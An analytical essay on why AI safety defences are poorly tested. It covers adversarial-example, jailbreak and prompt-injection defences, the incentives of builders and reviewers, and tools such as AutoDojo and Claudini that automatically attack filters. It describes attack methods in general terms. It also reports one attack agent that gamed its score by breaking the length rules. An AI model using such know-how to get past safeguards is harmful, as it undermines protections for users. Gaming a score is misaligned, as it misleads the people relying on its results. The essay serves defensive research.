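The best-known account of the problem comes from Carlini (2020), in *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*, a blog post he wrote after he and three colleagues broke thirteen image defences. He blamed the weak tests on three things: testing a defence properly is hard, too few reviewers can judge the tests, and builders have little incentive to be thorough. His argument about incentives has four premises:

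1. A builder has spent about six months on a defence.
2. If the builder breaks it, the paper becomes unpublishable, because "people don't accept negative results".
3. No reviewer demands a strong attack.
4. Time is limited, and developing a strong attack takes a lot of it.

Carlini concludes that the builder will probably spend the remaining time on something else and publish a defence that has faced only weak attacks. He doesn't think that anyone sets out to do a bad evaluation. A builder who runs the standard attacks, sees them fail and starts writing the paper may sincerely believe that the defence works.

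The six months matter here because the builder probably has nothing else ready to submit, although the time itself is already spent and should not count. A doctoral student who needs a publication to graduate has more to lose from a broken defence than a professor with ten other papers under way.

Researchers do sometimes publish failures. Redwood Research published the weaknesses of its injury classifier, although only after publishing the original paper. But researchers seem to expect little credit for negative results. *Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) describes a researcher who found that a new training method looked better than the usual one only because the new method's inventors had set up the usual one badly. He said that the research community would not value a paper about this, and he documented it only on Twitter.

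A builder who finds a flaw in a defence could also publish a narrower claim, such as security against an attacker who can't see the model's parameters. According to Carlini, good papers with restricted threat models existed in 2020, but conferences never accepted them.

Reviewers do demand some kind of attack. By Carlini's count, ten of the thirteen papers had tried an adaptive one. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) calls adaptive testing a prerequisite for credible claims about the safety of language models. Practice lags behind this standard, though. Nasr and colleagues criticised builders for relying on static tests, including the AI company xAI and the team behind the Llama models. A year later, Zhang and colleagues still described adaptive testing of defences for web-browsing agents as limited in scope.

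Reviewers ask for an attack but often can't tell whether it is strong. *Revisiting JBShield* cites a re-test of Circuit Breakers by Leo Schwinn and Simon Geisler, who made three changes to an attack from the original evaluation. The modified attack succeeded every time against both released models. A reviewer who checked only that the original Circuit Breakers paper included this kind of attack would have been satisfied.

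The time needed to develop a strong attack depends on the attacker's experience. Carlini said on The Cognitive Revolution that the first of his three breaks of the 2024 conference defence took him an hour or two, because he could compare it with a long list of defences he had already broken. A builder without that experience might need weeks. AI agents may be reducing this difference. *Claudini* (2026) describes agents that automatically improved attack programs until they beat more than 30 existing methods, without inventing any fundamentally new kind of attack. Those programs need white-box access, which builders always have to their own defences, so lack of time is a weaker excuse for not testing a defence against strong attacks in 2026 than it was in 2020.

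One of Carlini's observations does not fit well with his argument about incentives. In some of the thirteen papers, the builders argued at length that their good results did not come from attack programs getting stuck, which they already knew to be a common mistake, and they were wrong every time. They had spent time on the right question, so a lack of skill or a lenient view of their own reasoning explains their failure better than a lack of motive. Measuring how much incentives matter would require changing the rewards for some builders and not for others, then comparing how well they test, and nobody seems to have done this.

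### An illustrative model

A simple model shows how large the incentive gap could be. The numbers below are invented and stand for career value in arbitrary units.

Suppose a builder has finished a defence with a flaw that a careful search would find. Publishing the defence unbroken is worth V, and reporting its failure is worth W. The builder loses L if an outsider later breaks the published defence, which happens with probability d. A builder who publishes without searching can therefore expect V − dL, while one who finds the flaw and reports it gets W. Searching leaves the builder better off only if dL is greater than V − W, and the time it takes raises that threshold further.

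| Situation | V | W | L | d | Publish without searching | Find and report the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 1 | 5 | 0.2 | 9 | 1 |
| Failures earn more credit | 10 | 8 | 5 | 0.2 | 9 | 8 |
| An outside break is certain | 10 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| A break costs four times as much | 10 | 1 | 20 | 0.2 | 6 | 1 |
| More credit and likelier attacks | 10 | 8 | 5 | 0.5 | 7.5 | 8 |

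At the starting point, publishing without searching is worth nine times as much as reporting the flaw. Three changes could reduce this advantage. Journals and conferences could publish failures, which would raise W. Somebody could make outside attacks more likely, for example by paying bounties for successful ones, which would raise d. Or the research community could make a public break more damaging to the builder, which would raise L.

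None of the three is enough alone with these numbers. Even if every flawed defence were certain to break, the builder would still do better by not searching. Searching is the better choice only in the last row, where failures get much more credit and outside attacks are more common, and only by half a unit.

That half unit justifies very little work. If there is only a 50% chance that the defence has a flaw the builder can find, the expected gain from searching falls to a quarter of a unit. If a paper worth 10 units takes 130 working days, a quarter of a unit corresponds to about three days of work. The search would be worthwhile for someone with Carlini's experience, but not for someone who needed a month for it.

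In the model, a builder who finds a flaw reports it. A dishonest builder could find a flaw and publish the defence anyway, losing only the time spent searching. The incentive not to look therefore applies mainly to honest builders, who know they would feel bound to act on what they found.

The model also leaves out repairs, which are the main reason for builders to test their own work. Suppose a builder who finds a flaw can fix it quickly with probability r and then publish a sound defence, with a payoff of 10. At the starting point, searching would be the better choice if 10r + (1 − r) were greater than 9, so r would have to be above about 89%. A builder early in a project, with time to try a different design, might have a chance that good, but one who starts looking two weeks before the deadline probably doesn't.

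### Too few expert reviewers

Reviewers could close much of the gap by rejecting weakly tested defences, because only builders who had tested properly would then get V. In 2020, Carlini estimated that the most recent rounds of ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the three main machine-learning conferences, had each received 50 to 100 papers proposing defences. Few reviewers knew how to check them, so some papers would get through by luck.

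Some defence papers can easily escape expert review even when the chance for each is small. If a conference receives 75 defence papers, and each has a 5% chance of going only to reviewers who can't judge its tests, then about four will escape expert review on average. The chance that at least one does is 98%.

Carlini's impression was that reviewers also rejected any defence whose results were not amazing or that did not claim to work under every threat model. He thought basically any paper making such a claim was wrong, so reviewers were asking for something that almost no correct paper could provide.

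This kind of selection can fill a conference with weak tests even if no builder responds to incentives. Ten teams might each build a defence that would be 30% accurate under the best possible attack. Teams that ran strong attacks would report 30%, and teams that happened to run weak ones would report 60% or 80%. If reviewers accepted the papers with the highest figures, they would mostly accept the ones with the weakest tests.

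Reviewers sometimes missed errors that could be spotted without specialist knowledge. Carlini describes a paper at the 2023 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy that reported an attack success rate of only about 30% when the attacker could change each pixel by up to 2.5. Pixel values ran from 0 to 1, so a change of 1 was enough to replace any picture with any other. The paper also claimed that its defence resisted an attacker who could overwrite the central 90% of the image, which contains nearly all of the handwritten digits the model was supposed to recognise. Carlini felt bad about criticising the reviewers, who are volunteers with their own deadlines, but thought they had been either unable to do the work or too busy to do it properly.

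The reviewing load has grown since then. NeurIPS submissions rose from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025 (*Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs*, 2025). ICLR (2026) received 19,525 valid submissions, and 18,054 reviewers wrote 76,139 reviews, or about four each. The organisers suspected that some reviewers were having chatbots write their reviews, so they ran two detection programs on every review and told the senior reviewers which ones both programs had classed as entirely machine-written.

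For its 2027 conference, ICLR limited each author to 20 papers and new authors to one. Its organisers explained that peer review needs many experts and that checking whether a paper is correct can take a huge amount of work. About 20% of the papers submitted in 2026 had no author qualified to review for the conference. Hiemstra (2026) put the number of submissions for 2027 at 60,000, about three times the 2026 figure, but the source is a Mastodon post, which is weak evidence for the exact number.

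There seems to be no recent count of defence papers, so we can't say how many now go without expert review. There are almost certainly fewer experts per paper than there used to be. Some journals are trying automated reviews. In July 2026, *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) began giving every submission one AI-generated review, which assesses only whether the work is sound. Such a review could plausibly catch an impossible pixel value. Judging whether an attack was as strong as possible is much harder, because it usually requires building a stronger one.

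### Why few people attack

If reviewers can't catch weak defences, outside attackers have to find them after publication. The chance that they will, d in the model, depends on how many people attack published defences and how they choose their targets.

Carlini has broken more than 30 published defences and about a dozen unpublished ones. He is well known for saying that he has co-authored more attacks than the rest of the field combined. He told The Cognitive Revolution that this was probably true of papers attacking image defences as of about a year earlier, mostly because he enjoys the work and gets to it before other people do. He also said that in 2024 he had worked on only about two papers specifically about breaking defences.

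In his post about the 2024 conference defence, Carlini wrote that hundreds or even thousands of people could break such papers, and that he was surprised dozens weren't racing to do it. He offered to buy dinner for anyone who broke an adversarial-example defence from one of the four top security conferences and sent him the attack before he published his own. He left out the machine-learning conferences because they accept too many such papers.

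The offer was partly a joke, but it shows how little reward there is for breaking defences. An attacker who breaks a defence with a known technique has discovered nothing new about attacks, so the result may not make a publishable paper. Carlini said in the interview that people who know how easy a defence is to break won't write papers saying so. The defences with the worst tests are often the easiest to break, so they are among the least rewarding targets.

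Attackers choose their targets selectively, too. Outsiders attacked most of the 2018 conference defences, so their builders faced a very high d. The builders could not have known this when they submitted their papers, though, and a builder's decisions depend on the risk they expect. Attackers also prefer popular defences, since breaking a tool with many users makes a more important paper. A builder who expects a defence to attract little attention can therefore expect few attacks.

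### The dispute over Glaze

Attackers can also lose goodwill. Ben Zhao's research group at the University of Chicago made Glaze, a free tool for artists who don't want image generators to copy their style. It makes small changes to a picture before the artist posts it, so that a model trained on the picture should learn the wrong style. Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, tested Glaze and similar tools, which together had millions of downloads. They concluded that simple, widely available techniques could defeat the tools, and that the tools gave artists a false sense of security. One technique added random noise to a picture and then used an image generator to redraw it at a higher resolution, which removed much of the protection.

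Carlini was one of the four attackers. He wrote "Why I attack" after someone forwarded him messages that Zhao had posted about him on a public chat server with 15,000 members. According to Carlini, Zhao believed that he did not care about improving security. Carlini replied that he attacks systems mainly because he enjoys puzzles, and added that people can't fix something unless they know it is broken.

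He also defended publishing the attack without waiting for a repair. He gives website owners time to fix a flaw because their repair protects everyone. An artist who has posted a protected picture can't change the copies that other people have already downloaded. Someone who wants to imitate the artist can save the pictures, wait for an attack and then train a model on them. Delay would lead more artists to post pictures under a protection that had already failed. He had sent Zhao's group a draft to check for errors.

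The public reply on Glaze's website was much more polite than the chat messages Carlini described. Glaze's builders thanked the attackers for testing the tool rigorously and for telling them before publication. They confirmed that the attack significantly affected the first version of Glaze and had some effect on version 2.0, but argued that it often damaged the picture, especially faces and heavily textured art, so an imitator lost some of the style along with the protection. After receiving the attackers' code, they added that it produced better pictures than their own reimplementation had. They released version 2.1 with extra protection.

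The builders mainly disagreed with the view, which they attributed to the paper, that imperfect protection is worse than none. They compared Glaze with antivirus programs, firewalls and spam filters, which are useful although attackers sometimes get past them. They said that most artists understand this and will update the tool and treat their pictures again.

This is a good answer for pictures that nobody has copied yet, but a weaker one for the rest. Updating a spam filter protects the next email, but updating Glaze does nothing for a picture that someone saved as training data last year. A tool that makes copying harder or less accurate can still help an artist who has no alternative, as long as the artist knows how limited the protection is. Much of the dispute is therefore about how much protection artists thought they were getting.

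Zhao's group has also tested attacks as critically as others have tested Glaze. In *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS*, Shan, Wu and colleagues (2023) ran an earlier attack with its inventors' code and reported several limitations. A builder with many users has a strong reason to answer attacks quickly, since users may otherwise leave.

Disputes like this probably discourage some people from attacking published defences. Carlini reports that several people he respects tried to talk him out of publishing his criticism of the 2024 conference paper. He has an established reputation, and he felt free to name Zhao because Zhao is a professor with a permanent post. A student who breaks a senior researcher's defence may later need that person's approval for a job or a paper.

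### A prize for a broken method

Builders don't always lose much when someone publicly breaks their defence. InstaHide, from a team at Princeton University, was designed to let hospitals and others train a model on private pictures without revealing them. It mixed each picture with several others, then multiplied every pixel value by 1 or −1 at random.

*An Attack on InstaHide* (Carlini, Deng and colleagues, 2020) showed how to reconstruct the private pictures. The attack grouped the encoded pictures that came from the same original, then worked out what each original looked like. Carlini put the cost at less than $20 of rented computing. The random signs did not help, because anyone can ignore a sign and keep the number. They also weakened the defence, because the program chose them with a predictable random number generator. The attackers worked out the generator's settings for about $4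 of computing and recovered the pictures exactly.

About a month later, InstaHide won second place in the Bell Labs Prize. Princeton University's *Bell Lab Prize honors Princeton team* reports that the award was $50,000 and that the competition drew 208 proposals from 26 countries. Carlini (2020) called the award a grave error in *InstaHide Disappointingly Wins Bell Labs Prize, 2nd Place*. He first wrote that the builders had not withdrawn their entry, then added a correction two days later, after they told him that they had informed the committee of the attack. The committee had awarded the prize anyway. In the model's terms, L was close to zero, at least for the prize.

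The committee may have wanted to reward a promising idea. InstaHide's builders argued that the attack needed many encoded versions of each picture, so InstaHide could still be safe with fewer, and that they had never meant it to be as strong as the encryption used for critical systems. Carlini objected that the paper had never said this. Luo, Xiao and colleagues (2022) later showed in *A Fusion-Denoising Attack on InstaHide with Data Augmentation* that a simple change to InstaHide would stop the original attack, and then broke the changed version as well.

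Carlini's deeper complaint was that InstaHide's paper claimed privacy without defining it, so nobody could prove the claim false. A vague claim lowers the chance of a public break, because an attacker has nothing definite to refute and the builder can reply that the attack misses the point. Four months after presenting the method, the builders gave outsiders something definite to attack by releasing a public challenge to recover a set of encoded pictures. The attackers solved it within a week. Without that challenge, the attack would have been much easier to dismiss. Carlini also praised the paper's first author, a student, for careful experiments and clear code, so the case is a poor example of bad faith.

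### A proposed track for refutations

When a published paper turns out to be wrong, readers may never find out. Schaeffer and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that the largest machine-learning conferences can't force anyone to withdraw an accepted paper and generally have no way to attach a correction. Critics mostly use blogs and social media, where a builder can ignore them until people lose interest. Much the same happened with the 2024 conference defence, except that Carlini kept up his criticism.

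Schaeffer and colleagues proposed that conferences create a "Refutations and Critiques" track, with its own reviewing standards and a link from each accepted critique to the paper it criticises. The criticised authors would take part in the review. Schaeffer and colleagues argued that critiques have a harder time in ordinary review because many reviewers don't care about the work being criticised, and a few are connected to it. As an example of how much less attention critiques get, they cited a published rebuttal to the conclusion of a famous paper on adversarial examples, which has about 2% as many citations as the original. They chose this single pair to make their point, so it is weak evidence about the average.

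Schaeffer and colleagues admitted that refutations can be wrong too. In 2025 a team reported that an image defence called Ensemble Everything Everywhere was not robust, then found errors in its own experiments and revised its claims. This risk is a good reason to review attacks as strictly as defences, which blogs can't do. Schaeffer and colleagues also acknowledged that a special track could attract trivial or hostile papers. Many weak critiques would take up the time of reviewers, who are already in short supply.

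NeurIPS published the proposal as a position paper in 2025, and its 2026 conference includes two changes in the same direction. NeurIPS (2026) lets authors submit a paper as a "Negative Results" contribution, but says the standard for significance and originality is high. Its two examples are a proof that several definitions of fairness conflict and a study that overturned a common belief about why neural networks work. A builder who finds that their own new filter doesn't work would struggle to meet that standard, so W has probably risen for surprising failures but hardly at all for ordinary ones.

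The other change makes the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, an existing competition for checking published results, an official track. NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* describes this as an experiment. The papers are reviewed at TMLR and presented at the conference, but they do not appear in its proceedings.

This track covers only part of what the proposal asked for. A study that reruns a builder's code will often confirm the reported figure, even if the builder's attack was too weak. The track does accept work on whether findings hold more generally, so an attacker could probably submit a stronger attack under that heading. But it covers only papers published since 2025 in top machine-learning conferences and journals, which excludes the 2024 defence and others published at security conferences.

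### Attack papers that win awards

An obvious objection is that attack papers can do very well. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* won a best paper award at ICML in 2018 and is one of the most cited papers in the field. A workshop gave the attack on Glaze a spotlight, and ICLR accepted it the following year. Schaeffer and colleagues themselves mention an award-winning critique of reinforcement learning research.

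These successes and Carlini's own career show that attackers are sometimes well rewarded. But the successful papers usually broke many defences at once, exposed a general mistake or attacked something popular. The 2018 paper did the first two. An attacker who breaks one obscure defence by changing one line of code is more likely to get a blog post out of it than a paper. Attackers therefore tend to save up defences and break them in batches, so each one may go unbroken for a year or two.

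Rewards for attackers also do little for builders who find their own flaws. If conferences gave more awards for attack papers, d would rise but W would not change, and the table shows that a high d is not enough on its own. A builder can sometimes still be rewarded by turning a failure into an attack paper, for example by showing that the flaw affects every defence of the same kind. This requires a generally important flaw and the skill to demonstrate it on other people's systems.

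### Companies with a release date

The calculation is different for companies that sell AI models. A company that finds a flaw in its safeguards before release can usually fix it and release the model later, so it loses the cost of a delay, not the whole value of the product. Attackers are also almost certain to try to break the safeguards. If W is 8, d is 0.9 and L is 5, searching for flaws is clearly worthwhile, since dL is 4.5 and V − W is only 2.

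That result depends on how much a break harms the company, which may be very little if it can repair the model quickly. Carlini's team gave OpenAI 90 days to address an attack that made ChatGPT reveal some of its training data, and told the company about another attack early enough for it to release a fix before publication. If L were 1, dL would be 0.9, and the company would do better to release first and patch later. A company that lets people download its model can't patch later, because it doesn't control the copies.

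L also counts only the company's own losses. If someone gets past a chatbot's safeguards and uses it to commit a crime, most of the harm falls on other people. An early release can therefore be worthwhile for the company when it would not be for society as a whole. Laws and lawsuits can reduce this difference by making the company pay for more of the harm.

Companies appear to respond to these pressures differently. In its comparison, FAR.AI easily found universal jailbreaks for two leading models and found none for two others, although all four companies compete in the same market. The difference suggests that management decisions matter as well as deadlines, but it doesn't show what each company knew when it released its model. Companies may also give outsiders more access. thezvi reports in *AI #197*, a newsletter from December 2026, that OpenAI will allow some form of evaluators embedded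 in the company. These evaluators would change the company's incentives most if they could start work before the release date and publish what they found.

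## How builders can attack their own work

Builders can search for flaws in their own defences in several ways, each of which addresses a different reason for missing them. For example, a checklist helps a builder who lacks experience, but does little for one who would rather not know whether the defence fails.

### Checklists

The best-known checklists come from attackers, who noticed that they were doing things builders weren't. Carlini posted one in 2018 and expanded it with colleagues the following year in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. Much of the 2018 list is practical. The attack program should start from at least ten random points and take at least 1,000 steps, because no realistic limit on an attacker would allow 100 steps and forbid 1,000. The builder should also try attacks that don't use gradients, and test random changes on about a hundred images. If random changes fool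 the model on an image where the attack program failed, the program isn't working well.

The most important step is to think of an attack that could defeat this particular defence and try it. The 2019 paper says that once the design is finished, builders must "completely switch their frame of mind" and try as hard as they can to show that the defence doesn't work.

The practical items give a novice some of an experienced attacker's knowledge, so they help with problems that earlier builders also missed. The main instruction is much harder to follow, because nobody can list the attacks that suit a defence before it exists. In 2020, *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* reported that even researchers who tried to follow the guidelines could evaluate their defences poorly. Tramèr and colleagues found the flaws in thirteen defences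 by reading each paper for reasons why the defence might still be vulnerable, then reading the code for more ideas. Builders can do the same, but it is harder for them because they have already spent months collecting reasons why their defence should work.

Builders can also use published advice to justify a weak test. In their 2017 attack on ten detectors, Carlini and Wagner included an attacker who did not know that the detector existed. Their only purpose was to show that some detectors failed even then. By 2019 they regretted not making this clear, and asked other researchers to stop citing the paper to justify such tests.

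### Results that cannot be right

Some checks need almost no skill, because they compare results whose order the builder knows in advance. These come from the 2018 list.

| What the results should show | Why |
|---|---|
| An attack with many steps does at least as well as one with a single step | The longer attack can do everything the shorter one can |
| A white-box attack does at least as well as a black-box one | The attacker can ignore the extra information |
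| Success never falls when the attacker may make larger changes | The smaller changes are still available |
| With no limit on the changes, the attack always succeeds | The attacker can replace the picture with a different one |

If any of the checks in the table fails, the attack program probably has a fault. The checks also counter motivated reasoning, because they give a builder who only investigates bad news a reason to question a high robust accuracy.

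Carlini used a stronger check on the 2024 conference defence, and it needs no experiment. Suppose that pixel values run from 0 for black to 1 for white, and that the attacker may change each pixel by up to 0.5. Every pixel value is within 0.5 of 0.5, so the attacker can turn any picture into the same plain grey one. The classifier then has no information about the original. If there are ten equally common classes, always giving the same answer for grey is right 10% of the time, and answering at random does no better on average, so no defence can have a robust accuracy above 10%.

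The 2024 paper claimed more than 60% accuracy on handwritten digits. Only a faulty test could have produced that figure, and a reviewer could have worked this out without running any code.

The argument also applies to smaller changes. If two pictures from different classes differ by no more than 2ε at any pixel, an attacker who may change each pixel by up to ε can turn both into the picture halfway between them, so the classifier must get at least one wrong. When ε is 0.5, this applies to every pair of pictures from different classes. At 0.3, the usual limit for these digits, it applies to hardly any, because the digits are nearly black and white and two different ones almost always differ by more than 0.6 at some pixel. This check would therefore miss a faulty result at 0.3. The argument also fails for a detector that can refuse images, since it can refuse the halfway picture.

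There is no similar limit for language models, because there is no agreed measure of how far a message may change. The nearest substitute is to run the same attack on the model without its defence. If the attack fails there too, its failure against the defended model is not evidence that the defence works.

### Playing the attacker

Telling builders to change their frame of mind is often not enough to make them do it. The psychologist Gary Klein proposed a method, the pre-mortem, in a 2007 article in *Harvard Business Review*. Before a project begins, the leader asks the team to imagine that it has failed completely. Each person writes down possible reasons alone, then everyone reads theirs out in turn, and the leader uses the list to improve the plan. The builders of a filter could imagine that a stranger has broken it in an afternoon, and write down how the stranger did it.

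People are lenient when they read arguments they agree with. It should help if everyone in a review meeting starts by assuming that the defence failed, because for a few minutes colleagues can show their skill by finding flaws without seeming disloyal.

Klein's evidence was a 1989 experiment by Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington. People who treated an outcome as certain gave more reasons for it, and more specific ones, than people who thought it might not happen. The certainty mattered more than whether they looked forwards or backwards in time. Klein wrote that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying reasons for future outcomes, but the researchers counted the reasons without testing whether they were correct.

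In 2010 Klein and two colleagues asked people to review a plan for a flu epidemic, and found that a pre-mortem lowered the reviewers' confidence in the plan more than other ways of criticising it did. Lower confidence is useful for a builder who would otherwise stop testing too soon. But the study did not show that the plans improved, and a team can only list the attacks it can imagine.

Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on the theory of AI safety, uses a stricter version. In the centre's 2021 report on *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, he, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu alternate between two roles. The "builder" proposes a way to train an AI system, and the "breaker" describes a plausible, though not necessarily likely, situation in which it would fail. The builder then has to change the proposal or explain why the situation can't arise.

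"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" uses the example of an AI system that guards a diamond. The builder wants the system to say truthfully whether the diamond is still there, and proposes training it on questions that people can already answer. The breaker replies that the system might learn to say what a person watching the cameras would believe. Those answers would be correct in training but wrong as soon as someone tampered with the cameras. Making this objection takes a few minutes and may save months of work.

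The builder and attacker roles alternate before anyone writes code, so the builder loses very little by giving up an idea. This helps keep builders from clinging to a defence because of the work they have already put into it. It does less about blind spots, since one person playing both roles has the same knowledge in each. A builder who drops every proposal with a conceivable failure will also drop some that would have worked well enough in practice.

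Two teams could also swap defences for a week or two before submitting their papers. Each defence then gets an attacker who has no attachment to it, probably knows the field and can ask its builders how it works. The swap also deals with some of the builders' blind spots and, unlike a separate attack team, needs no extra staff. But teams from the same laboratory may have the same idea of what an attack looks like, as Babbage and Gilbert did, and may go easy on each other because both want to publish. There seems to be no controlled comparison between swapped tests and builders' own tests of machine-learning defences.

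### Deciding the effort in advance

Builders who test their own defences also decide when to stop. Attacks usually succeed more often with more effort, so a builder who stops after a long run of failures will publish a lower attack success rate than one who keeps going. Even honest builders can do this, because a run of failures feels like a natural place to stop.

Builders can set the attacker's budget before the test and report it. *RATION* (2026), which limits an agent's actions according to their risk, gave its attackers a description of the defence and up to 200 runs of the agent for each task. The paper also discloses that it tuned these attacks only against its own defence, so readers know that the rival defences might look stronger than they are.

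Reporting the attack budget in the finished paper shows how hard the builder tried. Writing it in a dated plan before the test also shows that the builder didn't choose it after seeing some results. Either one narrows the incentive gap a little, because a reviewer who can't judge an attack's quality can still see, for example, that the builder made only 20 attempts.

### Attack programs without a stake

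An automated attack is unaffected by a builder's attachment to the defence or by a paper deadline. AutoAttack, a set of four attacks with no settings for a builder to adjust, was an early attempt to use this advantage. Croce and Hein ran it on published image defences in 2020.

Settings matter because small details can stop an attack. A classifier gives each class a score and picks the highest. If a builder multiplies every score by 1,000, the classifier gives the same answers, but the gradient that a standard attack follows can shrink until the computer rounds it to zero. The classifier then appears robust. Multiplying the scores doesn't affect one of AutoAttack's components, because it uses a ratio of score differences.

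AutoAttack, a set of four attacks, cut the reported robust accuracy of 13 published models by more than 10%. Croce and Hein proposed it as a minimum test for any new defence. It helps unskilled builders and prevents them from choosing convenient settings. But because the four attacks are known and don't change, a builder can design a defence that stops them and little else.

Language models can write a new attack for each defence. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents could break image defences as human researchers do. The best combination of agents broke 87% of 24 exercise defences but only 37% of real ones. The exercises came from a Google self-study course, which had rewritten published defences to make them easy to analyse.

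An earlier version of a paper by Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) describes a search of more than 600,000 papers that found 211 distinct defences with public code. Most of the code still would not run after a few hours of work, which left 51 implementations. An agent attacking one of these defences counted as successful if it cut the defence's accuracy to less than half its normal level.

The agents worked in four stages, and most failures came early. The best agent in that version got 31 of the 51 defences to run properly, calculated gradients for 22, made a simple one-step attack work on 13 and broke 11. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of TensorFlow, because the agents kept calling functions that the old version doesn't have.

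A builder has an advantage over those agents because the builder's code already runs. The builder can therefore skip the first stage, which stopped the agent on 20 of the 51 defences. Among the defences that did run, the agent broke about a third. The models are from 2025 and AI agents have improved greatly since, so an agent that a builder used now would probably break more. The test would also be cheap, since the most expensive agent in the earlier version cost under $4 per defence.

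The agents in *Claudini*, from March 2026, improved attack programs instead of attacking a defence directly. On one of OpenAI's open safety filters, their best program succeeded on 80% of test requests, compared with just under 50% for the best existing method. The agents' programs also forced a version of MetaSecAlign to produce a chosen word in all 50 tests, while the best earlier method succeeded in 82%. An earlier summary of the work gave much lower figures for the same filter, 40% for the agents and at most 10% for existing methods, so the reported strength of a known attack can change a great deal between two versions of one study.

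The agents did best when they could read earlier attacks, but they also cheated. After about 95 attempts against the filter, one agent stopped finding real improvements and began to use a longer attack text than the rules allowed and to search for lucky random starting points. Its score improved in development but not on new cases. An automated attacker isn't biased in favour of the defence, but it optimises whatever score the builder gives it, so somebody has to check its results on new cases.

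Claudini proposes this kind of attack as the minimum test for any new defence. A company that buys a filter from somebody else may not have the model access needed to run such attacks.

### AutoDojo and the builders who used it on themselves

*AutoDojo*, from June 2026, needs only to observe whether an injection worked. It keeps a ranked list of the injections it has tried. In each round, a language model uses the list to guess what kind of defence it faces and why earlier attempts failed, then writes one new injection. AutoDojo tries it on several users' tasks at once, because a real attacker who leaves a malicious hotel review doesn't know who will read it. The standard limit is only six rounds.

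This raised the attack success rate against PIGuard from 0% to 28% on an agent built with GPT-4o-mini. The rate against DataFilter, another filter, rose from 12.6% to 33.4%. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rate against PIGuard rose only to 4.6%. Defences that restrict what the agent can do held up much better. They include CaMeL and a newer system, ROPE, which both track where information came from.

Ning Zhang and Chaowei Xiao, who worked on AutoDojo, had also helped to build PIGuard and DRIFT, two of the ten defences it tested. They published results showing that PIGuard, a filter, had failed and that attacks on DRIFT succeeded more than twice as often as the fixed attack had suggested. Publishing them may have been easier because several of the same team had built ROPE, which did well, so they had less to lose by breaking their older defences.

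AutoDojo is still a fairly weak attacker. Nasr and colleagues' search program got past PIGuard far more often, though on two other models, and even that program succeeded in fewer scenarios than their human contestants did together. In some cases AutoDojo did worse than the fixed attack it started from, because its rules require the final injection to differ from the starting ones. A real attacker would use whichever attack worked better, so a builder should report the higher of the two success rates.

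### Choosing the tool and the tasks

An automated attacker has no attachment to the defence, but the builder still chooses the tool, and some tools are much stronger than others. *CoDeL* (2026) tests its defence for AI agents with AutoDojo and reports an attack success rate of 8.1%, compared with 18.9% for MetaSecAlign, the best rival. Nasr and colleagues and Claudini's agents both beat MetaSecAlign nearly every time. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the tasks differed and Claudini's agents had far more access, but they make CoDeL's lead over MetaSecAlign much less impressive.

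CoDeL's builders used a second adaptive tool, which succeeded 12.4% of the time. Using several tools is sensible, but they may all leave out the same kind of attack. *AutoPI* (2026), a later automated attacker, looks for different kinds of attack rather than many versions of one that works. Its designers point out that a test which omits a technique can overstate a defence's strength, even if it adapts well within the techniques it includes.

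The choice of tasks also affects how often attacks succeed. AutoDojo sorted users' requests by how much they left open. When a request gave every detail, such as a new address to save, attacks got past PIGuard 17.3% of the time. When a request let outside text decide what to do, such as "do everything on my to-do list", they succeeded 54.2% of the time. A builder who tests mostly precise requests will get a low rate, even without intending to.

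### The test that APEX left out

*APEX* (2026) shows that a builder's choices can be hard to judge even when they are disclosed. Before an agent reads any untrusted text, APEX turns the user's request into a contract that lists the allowed actions and where each detail, such as a recipient's address, may come from. It then blocks any action the contract doesn't support. It also plants fake values in the text. If one turns up in an action, the agent has used information it shouldn't have.

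Its builders reported a 0% attack success rate on five of six benchmarks and 0.56% on the sixth. Automated attacks tuned to the defence had a 0% success rate every time. The builders also tried AutoDojo on AgentDojo, the benchmark of office and travel tasks, but left it out. They explained in an appendix that it raised the success rate only slightly over the original attacks, and that this finding applied only to the attack and model they had tested.

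If an attack meant to be stronger barely raises the success rate, the defence may be strong or the attack may be weak. Running the attack on the undefended agent would help to tell which, but the builders gave no figures. Their explanation suggests that the attack was weak. If so, leaving it out was reasonable and even modest, since another 0% would have made APEX look better without showing that it was. But the omission is not evidence for APEX either. Publishing the figures in the same appendix would have taken a few lines and let readers decide.

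The paper's results on a different benchmark are more informative. There, AutoDojo raised the attack success rate against the undefended agent from 41% to 86%, so it was clearly strong enough for APEX's 0% to be some evidence that the defence works.

That test had weaknesses. APEX's builders gave AutoDojo four rounds instead of its usual six. They also chose which attack to report by first checking whether the user's own task succeeded, and only then whether the attack did. An injection that hijacked the agent but spoiled the user's task would therefore rank below one that had no effect, though an attacker who wants to steal a file may not care about the user's task. In another test, the adaptive attack appeared weaker than the original against a rival defence, succeeding 12% of the time instead of 23%. An attacker could have kept the original, so the check from the 2018 list applies here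 too. On one of the benchmarks, the adaptive test had only 44 cases, so by the rule of three, even zero successes would be compatible with a true success rate of nearly 7%.

The design gives better grounds for confidence than these tests do. APEX fixes the contract before the agent sees the attacker's text, so no rewording can add a new action to it. Its builders prove that it blocks every unauthorised action if three assumptions hold. One assumption is that a language model picks the right value when several would satisfy the contract. An attacker who had read the paper would probably target that choice. The three automated tools existed before APEX and were not designed to attack this step, so the builders would learn more from attacking it by hand than from running AutoDojo again.

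### A mistake that stronger attacks don't reveal

All these methods aim at a stronger attack or a more honest search, but the fault can also lie in the input the builder gives the defence. In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) studied guardrails, the filters placed in front of a chatbot. When a guarded chatbot refuses a harmful request, either the guardrail blocked it or the model itself refused. Papers usually report total refusals and credit them all to the guardrail.

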